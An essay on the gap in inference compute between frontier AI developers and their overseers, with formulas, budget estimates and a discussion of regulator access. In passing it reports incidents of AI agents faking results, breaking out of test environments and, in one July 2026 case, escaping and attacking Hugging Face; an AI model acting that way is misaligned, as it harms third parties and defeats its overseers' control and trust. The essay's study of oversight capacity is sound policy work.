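# The compute gap between AI developers and their overseers when both automate analysis

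## Who analyses frontier AI, and how computing power becomes analysis

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several governments have set up bodies to test the models or regulate the companies. Building and overseeing these models both require a lot of analysis, which includes testing each model, reading the records of what it did, investigating when it misbehaves, and writing or checking the documents that describe its risks. People used to do nearly all of this work. AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, can now do a large part of it for both the companies and their overseers.

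Running agents takes inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. AI companies have far more of it than the bodies that oversee them. Automation could narrow or widen the gap between the two sides.

### Developers, agencies and outside evaluators

Developers, which European law calls providers, are the companies that train frontier models. An agency is a public body that tests or regulates frontier AI, whether or not it has enforcement powers. Outside evaluators are non-governmental organisations that examine a developer's models or conduct, usually with the developer's permission.

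On 2 August 2026 the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). National authorities handle other AI systems within their borders (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

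The Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act website, gives the Office two main ways to investigate. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documentation that a developer has to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Under *Article 92*, if the documents are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Office may evaluate the model or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Access may be through an API (application programming interface, the connection by which outside software sends requests to a model) or extend to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and to require the developer to switch off the logging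 of what the evaluators do. It also allows the Commission, in an urgent case, to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open.

The Office began with formal requests for information, first sent in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred at each company, where these affected the EU and what the companies had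 changed since.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it examines the most powerful ones before their release. It has no direct regulatory powers, but it does have influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute shares its results with British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models include vulnerabilities it found.

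Its American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until 2026. In September of that year President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the press was calling the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and nobody at those companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to act on its results, as Transformer points out. The government can still act forcefully against a model, as it did in 2026 when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's, but the centre had only a peripheral part in that decision. The centre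 has stopped publishing its assessments, and its annual budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

The outside evaluators that matter most in this field are METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations with no power to compel anyone. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For now, developers largely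 decide whether evaluators get such access, although Europe has a legal route because the European Commission may appoint outsiders as its independent experts.

### What the agents work on

A developer can use its agents to analyse its own models and accidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of its internal investigation, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Page counts are a poor measure of effort, but the two reports illustrate the corresponding task for an agency, which is to rerun the developer's tests or read the underlying records so that the public need not rely on the developer's own summary.

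Developers can also use agents for compliance. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Agents can draft the documents for all of this, as well as replies to an agency's questions. The agency then has to read the replies and check whether they are true. In November, several organisations, including The Future Society, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about compute use and evaluation results.

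The third use is research, in which agents write code and run experiments that go into the next model. An agency does not need to match this work, because it is not building a model. It must test what the research produces, preferably before release, and track how quickly capabilities are changing. In November, the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum a survey of this kind, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Unlike the other two uses, research adds to the amount of AI that needs overseeing.

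### From a budget to findings

To turn money into analysis, an overseer first buys tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers price the use of their models per million tokens, and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. With a budget B and an average price p per token, an overseer can buy B / p tokens.

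Some overseers pay with API credits, which are prepaid use of a developer's models. Developers often give these to evaluators for free. An attacker who broke into one of METR's systems used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, and METR (2026) says it failed to notice partly because its ordinary evaluations use so many tokens. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, while the government is contributing £100 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits save the overseer money but make it depend on a company it may have to criticise. Under the European Commission's regulation, the Commission must consider any resources that independent experts share with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months, when it chooses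 those experts. The regulation does not mention credits by name, but the Commission would very likely take a large gift of them into account.

Besides charging for tokens, developers set rate limits, which cap the number of tokens a customer may use per minute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI first allowed METR and Redwood 40 million tokens a minute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. The material consisted largely of about 1,300 transcripts, each the full record of one agent's run, including its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, agents would need about two hours and 40 minutes to read the whole set once at the first limit and about 16 minutes at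 the last.

If L is the rate limit and t the number of minutes available, the number of tokens an overseer can actually use is

T = min(B / p, L × t)

so a larger budget is no help to an overseer that has already reached its rate limit. European law gives the AI Office some protection here, because a decision requesting access may specify a minimum throughput. That power attaches to the model under evaluation. It is less clear that the Office could use it to obtain a large supply of analyst agents for other work.

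An agent uses tokens at every step to read its instructions, the material it is analysing and much of what it has already done, and then to write some reasoning and take its next action. It can also split up a job and start more agents on the parts, so a single request from a person may start dozens of them. The agents produce reports containing summaries of transcripts, counts, charts and lists of suspicious passages.

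At the end come people, who decide which reports to believe. In the Hugging Face case the evaluators' agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and three researchers checked what they could. If each report takes k tokens to produce and h hours to check, and the staff have H hours between them, then

checked reports = min(T / k, H / h)

An invented example shows how the limits interact. An agency has $100,000 and two days, tokens cost $5 per million, and a report takes ten million tokens. The budget would buy 20 billion tokens, but at a rate limit of one million tokens a minute the agency can use only 2.88 billion in two days. That is enough for 288 reports and leaves more than $85,000 unspent. Ten staff working eight hours a day, at half an hour per report, can check 320 reports in that time, so they can check all 288. If the developer raises the limit to 40 million tokens a minute, the agency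 can spend its whole budget and receive 2,000 reports, but its staff can still check only 320. That is 32 more than before, and the other 1,680 go unchecked. Staff could check faster or have agents check other agents, but the checks would be less reliable.

A developer turns computing power into analysis through the same steps, but it depends on fewer outsiders. It needs no credits and sets its own rate limits. Its compute is still finite, and the chips it uses for analysis could instead serve customers or run experiments. When METR asked for the time of each action in the transcripts, OpenAI replied that reconstructing the times was not feasible within its time and compute constraints, so METR estimated them by another method.

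### Two expectations

Some expect cheap AI labour to let a small staff keep up. Agencies have trouble hiring. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An agency that cannot recruit two hundred engineers may still be able to afford two hundred agents, and it can start using them within hours. On this view, it matters little that the developer has many more agents, provided the agency has enough for its own task. The Hugging Face investigation gives this view some support, since METR judged that a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI assistance.

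Kevin Frazier, who directs AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law, expects worse. At a panel on 2 September 2026, he warned of a "tokenocracy", in which "only the folks who have tokens, who have access to GPUs" can do the research needed to hold the laboratories accountable. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models.) His example was the same investigation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he said METR and Redwood had worked on it unpaid, without all the relevant files and with $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

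Of these details, only the credits bear directly on Frazier's warning. The evaluators could read the evidence at that speed because the company under investigation paid for the reading and raised the limits on it. METR refuses payment from developers as a matter of policy, so the lack of a fee is weak evidence of who can afford to investigate. The missing files were a problem of access, which more compute would not have solved. Someone who holds the first expectation can reply that three people still got the reading done. Frazier is worried about cases where the developer is less willing, or where the next incident is too large to analyse with the tokens an overseer can obtain on its own.

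## Absolute and relative capacity: five ways to measure the gap

Whether a small agency can keep up with a frontier developer depends on whether it needs only enough agents for its own task or as many as the developer has. Automation can multiply the agency's capacity yet leave it further behind the developer.

### Definitions and formulas

Let A be the agency's capacity for analytic work in a given period and D the developer's. Both are in units of finished analysis, where one unit might be one transcript read and summarised to an agreed standard. (Units of compute would not do, because a hundred times more compute need not produce a hundred times more analysis.)

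The simplest measure is the agency's own level, A, which leaves the developer out altogether. The difference and the ratio compare the two sides directly:

difference = D − A

ratio = D / A

Coverage compares the agency with its workload instead. If W is the amount of analysis that proper oversight would require, then

coverage = A / W

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar measure, the "oversight gap", as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. The paper separates this gap from capacity, because an organisation may have the staff and tools for a review and still skip it to save money or through negligence. Coverage of 100 percent therefore means only that the agency could do all the work.

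W is also partly a matter of opinion. Chan and colleagues don't quantify how much oversight is needed, because people disagree about how much money and lost productivity it is worth. They track changes in the need instead. An agency that wants to report its coverage must choose a figure for W, and a developer may well argue for a lower one.

The last measure is delay, the time the agency would need to reach the developer's present level. It comes from development economics, where Sicherl's *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987) proposed measuring gaps in years as well as in differences and ratios. In one of its examples, men's average wage in 1976 was 37 percent higher than women's. Adjusted for inflation, women's average wage in 1976 was the same as men's in 1969, so women were seven years behind.

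That calculation looks back. To look forward, suppose the agency grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that its capacity after t years is A × e^(gt). Setting this equal to D and solving for t gives

delay = ln(D / A) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. An agency that doubles every year has a g of ln 2, or about 0.69.

By the time the agency reaches the developer's current capacity, the developer's capacity will usually have grown, so the agency has to grow faster than the developer to catch up. If the agency's capacity grows from A at rate g and the developer's grows from D at rate d, parity takes ln(D / A) / (g − d) years, and the agency never reaches it if d is at least g.

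### One example, measured five ways

In an invented example, a developer's capacity grows from 1,000 units of analysis to 100,000 in a year, while the capacity of the agency overseeing it grows from 10 to 200. A full review of a model takes 150 units. Before the agency had AI agents, its capacity grew 10 percent a year through hiring.

| Measure | Before | After | For the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
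| Agency's own level | 10 | 200 | Better |
| Difference | 990 | 99,800 | Worse |
| Ratio | 100 | 500 | Worse |
| Coverage, if a review still takes 150 units | 7% | 133% | Better |
| Coverage, if the work also grows a hundredfold | 7% | 1.3% | Worse |
| Delay, if the agency keeps growing twentyfold a year | 48 years | 25 months | Better |
| Delay, if the agency goes back to growing 10% a year | 48 years | 65 years | Worse |

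Whether automation shrinks the gap therefore depends on the measure. The head of the agency could correctly tell a parliamentary committee that her staff can now complete a full review, when a year ago they could have managed a fifteenth of one. A critic could tell the same committee, also correctly, that the developer's capacity has gone from 100 times the agency's to 500 times.

Coverage and delay can each rise or fall because they don't depend only on A and D. Coverage also depends on the amount of work, and delay on a forecast of the agency's growth, which makes delay easy to abuse. An agency that grew twentyfold by adopting agents for the first time probably cannot grow that much every year. If it doubled each year after that, the delay would be nine years.

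The difference and the ratio both got worse here, but they can also move in opposite directions. If the developer had grown only tenfold, to 10,000 units, the ratio would have improved from 100 to 50 while the difference widened from 990 to 9,800. According to UNU-WIDER, a United Nations institute for development economics, relative global income inequality fell over three decades, largely because China and other poor countries with large populations grew faster than rich ones. Absolute inequality rose over the same period, since a 10 percent rise is far more money for a millionaire than for someone with very little.

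Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the ratio and the difference move in opposite directions. If both sides are growing, a rising ratio always comes with a rising difference, but the difference can rise while the ratio falls. In their calculations, two disease rates each rose by a random amount, up to a doubling. When one rate started 200 times higher than the other, the difference widened 99.7 percent of the time, and the ratio rose in only about half of those cases.

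They recommend the difference for judging whether a disparity is shrinking and the ratio for judging whether it is on its way to disappearing. But the difference is a nearly useless measure of progress for an agency that starts very far behind. At the start of the example, the developer adds 10 units by growing 1 percent, and the agency would have to double to keep the difference from widening.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter to an agency that does not want to depend on a developer for its analysis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far they trail closed models in both capability and time. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, or four months. Its earlier estimate was around 7 points and three months. On these figures,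 the gap grew by about a seventh in points and a third in months, but both estimates are rounded averages, so the true changes could be quite different.

Delay is always measured in time, so it can also be compared across different scales. The World Bank compares countries this way: one might be 20 years behind another in health and 10 in education. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, longer than their average lag on the general index.

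### Reviewing a model before release

An agency that tests a model before its release needs enough capacity to run the tests, so coverage is the relevant measure. The tests take the same amount of work however many other agents the developer runs.

Absolute capacity matters too, although some people hold that only relative capacity does. In the example, the agency can finish a review for the first time even though the ratio went from 100 to 500, which those people would count as a serious loss. The ratio can also improve without increasing how much of the review the agency can do. If the developer shrank from 1,000 units to 100 while the agency stayed at 10, the ratio would improve tenfold, but the agency could still do only a fifteenth of the review.

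*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar pattern in the cost of training models. Better chips and algorithms make any fixed level of performance cheaper, so smaller actors reach it even while the leaders stay ahead. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The leading companies' classifiers had also improved, but that didn't matter to anyone who needed only 93 percent accuracy.

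Pilz and colleagues add that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely helps the leaders, and the others catch up. Parts of a safety review may have a similar ceiling. Once an agent has checked that a developer's documents contain every required section, a hundred more checks add little.

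All of this assumes a job of fixed size. Chan and colleagues list several ways in which automating AI research could increase the oversight it needs, including a larger volume of experiments and code, more errors, and higher stakes for each decision. They also list ways in which automation could help, such as better monitoring tools and detailed logs that make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. Suppose the work grows in step with the developer's capacity, so that W = cD for some constant c. Then

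coverage = A / (cD) = 1 / (c × ratio)

and coverage is just the ratio turned upside down. In the example c is 0.15, since 1,000 units of developer capacity come with 150 units of work and 100,000 come with 15,000. The fivefold rise in the ratio therefore cuts coverage to a fifth of what it was, from 6.7 percent to 1.3 percent. An agency can thus have good reason to worry about relative capacity even when nobody is opposing it, but only to the extent that the developer's capacity makes more work for it.

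### Disputes

Suppose instead that the agency accuses the developer of breaking the rules and the developer contests the accusation. The agency can build a much better case with 200 units than with 10. But for every unit the agency spends on the case, the developer can now spend 500 looking for flaws in it, up from 100. The agency may be less likely to win than it was before it had any agents, which suggests that its chances depend on more than its own capacity. Pilz and colleagues give law as an example of a field where a small advantage can bring large rewards, because a lawyer's aim is to defeat the other side's argument.

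The gap can be measured as the ratio of the two sides' capacities or as the difference between them. Hirshleifer (1989) showed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that economists can model lawsuits and other contests using either one. If both sides double their capacity, the odds stay the same in a contest that depends on the ratio, but shift further towards the larger side in one that depends on the difference. The difference seems the better measure when each extra unit of capacity produces another argument that the other side must answer, because unanswered arguments accumulate. The ratio seems better when the two sides are competing for a judge's limited attention.

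Absolute levels can still matter in a contest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment by both attackers and defenders tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. A regulatory dispute may have a similar turning point. The developer's second 50,000 units of analysis are unlikely to reveal many flaws that the first 50,000 missed, and an agency with a sound case may need only enough capacity to establish a few facts beyond doubt.

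### Warning of new dangers

When an agency's job is to warn of new dangers, delay is the most useful measure, because what counts is how long the government remains unaware of something the developer could already know. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of whoever spends most on compute, and to reach other actors later as costs fall. The time in between is when defenders can prepare, for example by using the leading models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the agency can spot a danger only when its own analysis reaches the developer's present level, its warning comes in time only if

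delay < time until the danger spreads

With a delay of 25 months, the agency would be in time for a danger that took three years to spread and far too late for one that took a year. High coverage would not protect it, because an agency can run every test on its list and still miss a danger nobody thought of when the list was written.

As Sicherl points out, faster growth on both sides shortens the delay even if the ratio stays the same. At a ratio of 100, an agency whose capacity doubles every year is 6.6 years behind, and one whose capacity grows tenfold every year is two years behind. So if automation speeds up growth equally on both sides, the agency sees each danger sooner after the developer does, even though the ratio hasn't changed. This helps if dangers keep spreading at their old speed, but if they spread faster by the same factor, they will have spread just as far as before by the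 time the agency sees them.

Late access also causes delay. A developer may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and an agency cannot shorten that wait by running more agents. The developer could remove this part of the delay by giving the agency access on the day its own staff began using the model, whatever the ratio between their capacities.

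## How much compute each side has, and which models it can run

Agencies and developers rarely publish how much compute they use for analytic work. The available figures cover an agency's whole budget, including salaries and offices, and a developer's whole compute bill, including serving customers and training new models. These totals are enough for a rough estimate of the compute ratio, which is the developer's inference compute for analytic work divided by the agency's.

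### Agency budgets

The American centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it got the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer. ABC News puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The loan probably explains the difference, because the two ratios imply similar British budgets of about $80 million and almost $90 million.

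In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, or about $160 million at $1.33 to the pound. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), doesn't specify how many years the money will cover. It would roughly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about half if spread evenly over four.

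The EU AI Office's size is easier to estimate from its staff than from its budget. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, who would cost €5.4 million a year at an assumed €150,000 each, excluding what the unit spends on running models.

If the American centre spent its entire $10 million annual budget on tokens, leaving nothing for staff, it could buy a trillion at an assumed price of $10 per million. At 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate limit in the Hugging Face investigation, it would use them up in about 42 hours.

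### Developer compute

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

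Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At Anthropic's rate, a developer would spend 16 times as much after two years, while the American centre's regular funding has stayed at $10 million. Even if the British institute's budget tripled, Anthropic's spending would also triple in under ten months.

A second way to compare the two sides is to count their chips. Epoch AI converts each developer's hardware into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At the end of 2025, by its median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million. The 90 percent confidence intervals are 1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 0.84 to 1.7 million for Anthropic.

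An agency could rent such chips. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* implies that one H100 currently rents for about $17,000 a year, so the American centre's entire budget of $10 million would rent roughly 600. Anthropic's fleet was about 2,000 times that size, and OpenAI's about 2,900 times. With the confidence intervals included, the ratios range from 1,400 to 3,600 across the two companies. Comparing money instead gives higher ratios, 4,000 for Anthropic and 5,000 for OpenAI, partly because both companies have expanded since the end of 2025.

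### How much of it goes on analysis

A ratio of several thousand is a poor measure of the gap in analytic work, because a developer uses most of its compute for other work. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the clearest breakdown. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. The rest, up to 7 percent, went to running the free version of Anthropic's model, Claude.

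Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, but leaked accounts suggest a larger research share. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times figure of about $19 billion for OpenAI's total research and development spending, but such totals normally include salaries. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a better guide. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion and booked $10.59 billion of that (62 percent) as research and development. These figures leave out OpenAI's other suppliers, and the payments to Microsoft may have covered more than compute.

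In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute on experiments that help it develop later models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Few of those experiments would help anyone decide whether a finished model was safe to release, so research compute shouldn't be counted as analytic compute either.

An agency would most like to know how many agents the developer has testing models, reading transcripts and writing compliance documents. Some figures exist, but they cover agents of all kinds. Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 at a time. According to OpenAI (2026), its median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, valued at the prices customers pay, and its researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. OpenAI's research organisation as a whole got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work,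 up from less than one before June. At $7,000 a day each, the American centre's whole budget would buy inference for fewer than six people for a working year.

These figures allow three estimates of what a large developer spends on analysing its own models and complying with regulation. All three use the prices customers pay, so they can be compared with an agency's spending.

For the low estimate, suppose 200 employees do this work and each uses $600 of tokens a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does. Over 250 working days, they would use $30 million of tokens. The number of employees is invented, but a developer with several dozen evaluators, some lawyers and a policy team could plausibly reach it.

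The middle estimate starts from Anthropic's 30,000 agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a $1.3 million bill in a month for 100 agents, or $13,000 each. An optimised fleet would have cost about $3,000 per agent a month. At those prices, running 30,000 agents all year would cost between $1.1 billion and $4.7 billion. If a tenth of them did analytic work, the developer would use $110 million to $470 million of tokens a year on it, with a midpoint of about $300 million.

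Automated monitoring could push the figure far higher. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If a developer spent $40 billion a year on compute, used half of it for inference and monitored all of that inference, monitoring would take $4 billion of compute, or a tenth of the total. Customers would have to pay much more for the same number of tokens. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers costs Anthropic 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the tokens produced with $4 billion of compute would sell for about $27 billion.

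The low estimate is about 0.01 percent of a $40 billion compute bill, the middle one is 0.1 percent and the high one is 10 percent. The table divides each estimate by three amounts an agency might spend on tokens in a year.

| Agency's spending on tokens | Low ($30 million) | Middle ($300 million) | High ($27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, a tenth of the American centre's budget | 30 | 300 | 27,000 |
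| $10 million, all of the American centre's budget | 3 | 30 | 2,700 |
| $40 million, about half of the British institute's budget | 0.75 | 7.5 | 700 |

The compute ratio could be below one or in the tens of thousands. Most of this uncertainty comes from the developer's side, and a developer could remove much of it by publishing how many tokens its evaluation and compliance teams use.

The middle column is probably the most accurate for work that both sides do, such as testing a model or investigating an incident. Almost all the compute in the high estimate goes to monitors that watch each agent as it works, which an agency doesn't need to copy. For an agency with the American centre's budget and a normal payroll, a ratio of a few hundred is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

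Two things make the agency's position worse than the table suggests. It has to divide its tokens among several developers, so if it splits them equally among five, each ratio is five times as high. A developer can also increase its analytic compute very quickly. According to its filing, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so in a serious dispute it could move chips from research to analysis for a week. The ratio of total compute, which is in the thousands, shows how large its advantage could become.

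### Why falling prices do not close the gap

Suppose that an agency spends B on tokens at the price p, and a developer spends S on its own analysis at a cost of u per token. The agency gets B / p tokens and the developer gets S / u, so

compute ratio = (S / B) × (p / u)

If better chips and software halve both p and u, p / u stays the same and so does the ratio. The agency's $10 million then buys two trillion tokens instead of one trillion, but the developer also gets twice as many.

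The ratio changes when one side's budget grows faster than the other's, or when the developer's price rises relative to its cost. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar after serving costs, as Tom's Hardware reports, so its price was about 1.1 times its cost. A year later it kept 85 cents, so its price was about 6.7 times its cost. If both budgets had stayed level and an agency had kept spending the same share of its money on Claude, Anthropic's compute advantage over the agency would have grown almost sixfold.

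This comparison is rough. The 85 percent is an average over all of Anthropic's paying customers, including subscribers, and the margin on tokens sold by the million may differ. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* describes a less steep rise in the company's margin, from 40 percent in 2025 to probably more than 80 percent for Fable, one of its latest models. The price would then have risen from 1.7 times the cost to more than five times.

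Either way, the difference is large enough to change the earlier illustration. The trillion tokens that would use up the American centre's annual budget would cost Anthropic about $1.5 million to produce, which is what it spends on compute every 20 minutes.

Anthropic arguably gives up more than $1.5 million when it uses those tokens itself. The company told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could have sold the tokens at full price. A finance director might well treat internal analysis as costing $10 million, which could make the company more sparing with it. But the company still has the tokens, and in an emergency it can use them without raising money.

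Skill matters as well, since two organisations can get very different amounts of analysis from the same number of tokens. If e is the amount of finished analysis each side gets per token, then

D / A = (S / B) × (p / u) × (e of the developer / e of the agency)

The optimised fleet would have cost less than a quarter of Steinberger's bill for the same number of agents, which gives some idea of the possible differences. A developer's staff use agents all day and can ask the people who built the model when something goes wrong. An agency that has just started may waste most of its tokens, but it can close this part of the gap through training and practice.

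Chip rents have been rising, but the cost of agent work may still be falling because each chip does more. According to the same blog post, spot prices, which are for chips rented at short notice, are more than 40 percent above their February 2026 low. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying more for scarce compute. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If chips also cost 40 percent more to rent, the cost of a given amount of agent work would have fallen by only about a fifth.

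Developers' own figures show a faster decline. In September, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that typical workloads cost about 25 percent less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. It attributed both reductions to a combination of lower prices and greater efficiency. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so a 20 percent price cut and a model that needs 25 percent fewer tokens would together make a task 40 percent cheaper. An agency that looked only at the price list would see half of that reduction. It should budget by the task and test the cost on its own work, since the tasks a company chooses for its announcement may be unusually favourable.

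Compute prices may also stop falling. The blog post argues that smarter models make the same chips more valuable, because the chips can then do work that customers will pay more for. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. The author acknowledges that a sudden supply of millions of such engineers would lower the value of each one. But even a much smaller price rise would hurt an agency on a fixed budget more than a developer that had already secured its compute. Anthropic has signed deals worth roughly $800 billion by Tom's Hardware's count, many of which run into the 2030s. Where those contracts fix the price, Anthropic would avoid an increase that the agency would have to pay.

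### Access to the newest models

Developers can also run better models, because they start using each one before anybody else. Lead time is how long a developer uses a model before an agency can use it or one as good. If the capability of the developer's best model doubles every T months, and the agency always works with what the developer had L months ago, then

developer's advantage = 2^(L / T)

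Any value for T depends on how one measures capability. A common measure is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The table uses two illustrative values.

| Lead time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |

If capability doubled every two months instead of every four, a six-month lead would give the developer an eightfold advantage instead of a 2.8-fold one. A one-month lead hardly matters at either speed, but a one-year lead matters a great deal, especially when progress is fast.

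Outsiders seldom know how long the lead is. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators cannot independently find out which models a company uses internally or what those models can do. Models that only employees use don't generate the complaints, press coverage and outside research that models used by customers do.

One of the few public clues is OpenAI's chart of spending on agents, which shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from around $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that spending jumped because employees got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. If he is right, the lead was five or six weeks, or a factor of about 1.25 with a four-month doubling time. But spending could have jumped for other reasons, such as better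 tools or a change in what managers expected, and a few employees may have had the model much earlier.

Kwon and Casper also note that companies can change internal models continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. An agency may therefore be testing a model that the developer's staff have already replaced with a better one. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to summarise their internal use every quarter, so a regulator relying on these summaries could learn of a model three months after staff began using it. At a four-month doubling time, the developer would by then have a 1.7-fold advantage. The regulator would also still be unable to run the model, because the summary doesn't provide access to it.

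Some agencies, such as the British institute, get access early. According to Transformer, the American centre seems to have tested one of the two Anthropic models that came under export controls only days before the model went offline. But early access for testing may not help with the rest of an agency's work. An agency may be allowed to test a new model for two weeks and still have to use older, publicly available models to read transcripts and check documents. Its lag is then close to zero for the model under test but several weeks or months for its analyst agents.

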